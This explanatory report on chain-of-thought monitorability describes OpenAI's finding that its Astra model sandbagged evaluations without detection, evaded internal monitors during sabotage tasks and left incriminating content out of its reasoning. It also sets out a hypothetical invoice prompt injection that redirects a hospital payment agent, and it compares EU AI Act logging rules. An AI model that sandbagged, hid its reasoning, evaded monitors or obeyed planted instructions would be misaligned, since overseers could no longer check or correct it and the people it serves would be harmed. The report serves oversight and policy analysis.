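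Access to the decoder also determines who benefits from a code. Kim and Kang (2026) designed AlienLM, a system that hides a user's text from the company running the model. It swaps each vocabulary item for another, one to one, and the user's computer reverses the swap without loss. The model needs further training to adapt to the swap. Across four models and seven benchmarks, AlienLM kept an average of over 81% of plain-text performance.

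In this arrangement, the user can read everything, but the company is not supposed to be able to read any of it. That protects private documents, but it could also prevent the company from noticing a dangerous request. A rule requiring only that the language be readable would not specify whether the user or the company must be able to read it.

### What OpenAI reported about its own models

OpenAI's position changed during 2026. In March, it began to report how well its models could control their chains of thought on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning should have trouble hiding anything in it. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their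 own reasoning*. Another OpenAI model, told to avoid "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

Forkast reports that six months later, Astra scored 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may not be comparable with the 0.3% in March, which was for reasoning of one particular length, but the rise from Sol to Astra is large.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.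 This would fit Korbak and colleagues' argument about long reasoning.

The overview also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less there. Human review of a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models would help distinguish the two explanations.

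A readability requirement might not have prevented this decline. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes lower monitorability as a drop in the amount of incriminating information in the chain of thought. A model can leave out such information while writing in clear English. A rule about language deals only with the first of the two properties measured in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which are legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

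OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research and says the results show the need for auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. The overview does not set a minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model. But the company has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

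Pachocki said in September that monitoring might become harder for reasons other than the new architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study, partly supports him. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make them better at controlling what they write. But some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought, so the critics were partly right too.

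The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the research behind the March scores, in which one type of reinforcement learning made chains of thought much less controllable. The effect probably depends on the kind of training and the data, so a simple rule such as "use less reinforcement learning" would not be a safe way to preserve monitorability.

Pachocki and colleagues conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although they call both of their measures imperfect. They also describe monitorability as central to OpenAI's safety cases, so OpenAI relies on a safeguard that its researchers expect to weaken. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report whether illegible and unfaithful reasoning has become more or less common, but publishing these results does not commit the company to act on them.

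### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The Act does not settle whether AI systems must use language that people can read. The high-risk category depends largely on use and includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. The logging rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to *Article 12: Record-Keeping*, an online edition of the Act.

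According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. None of these purposes explicitly refers to the system's internal reasoning. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise recommends logging each use of the model with its accompanying data.

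Developers' logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these logs are not enough to comply with the Act when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation. It calls for better records of how people and systems interact, which are different from a readable record of what happened inside the model.

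The Act's transparency articles also mainly concern outputs and decisions. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 50 requires, among other things, that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

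A loan system that reasoned in abstract tokens could probably meet these duties if its operator kept suitable logs and could explain each decision properly. Explaining decisions properly might be difficult, because an operator with no readable reasoning and no tested decoder would have little evidence to offer if a court or regulator asked for proof that an explanation was accurate. The articles therefore give operators some reason to keep readable records but do not require them. No court has yet had to decide how strong that reason is, since the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

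### Four possible rules

Regulators or companies could choose from at least four rules:

| Rule | What people can check | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable throughout | All written reasoning and messages | More tokens and computing time | The text may omit or misstate the real reasons |
| Readable where people or tools are involved | Requests, actions and the reasons given for them | Low | Plans made between those points leave no readable trace |
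| Unreadable with a tested translation | A translation with a known error rate | Building a translator and retesting it for each new model | Small errors add up, and claims about motives are hard to verify |
| No requirement | Whatever the developer chooses to keep | None at first | Competition favours cheaper methods even if nobody can audit them |

Suppose an attacker sends an invoice to an agent that pays a hospital's bills, with hidden text telling it to use a new bank account, and the agent obeys. If all the agent's reasoning has to be readable, a monitor may find a sentence about following the instruction, much like in the real example of the transfer ordered by a website. If only its exchanges with the payment tool have to be readable, the record might contain the new account number and the reason "invoice due". A translator would probably identify payment as the subject of the reasoning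 but could easily get the reason for the new account wrong. With no requirement, the hospital might have only its bank statement to show what happened.

The case for requiring readable language is much weaker for image and sound codes than for reasoning. An auditor can compare a decoded picture with the original photograph, but a plan has no original outside the model to compare it with. Banning learned image codes would give up useful technology for little gain in oversight, as long as developers keep the original images. The first rule is currently the best of the four for long reasoning before payments, cyber operations or other consequential actions, and for messages in which agents plan such actions together.

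Even this limited requirement would need a readability test, because ordinary English can also be hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) examined chats, code-related text and essays, and found that many recent models use constructions associated with reading difficulty more often than human writers do. A rule could require a sample of suitable readers to answer questions about the reasoning correctly, within a fixed time and without seeing the final answer.

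The requirement would also need to limit what a model can do without writing. A standard could limit the number of sequential steps a model takes between written tokens, and require tests of its dangerous capabilities with the chain of thought switched off and measurements of how often monitors catch deliberate misbehaviour. Kokotajlo asked for "thoughtful technical specifications" of this sort. Without them, a developer could comply by adding a readable commentary to reasoning that people cannot read.

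A good enough translator would change the balance between the first and third rules. It would have to identify planted motives in models it had not trained on, rarely report motives that were absent, and keep working when the model tried to mislead it. The published results are far from this. In Anthropic's hidden-motive test, the auditing system usually failed even with the translations.
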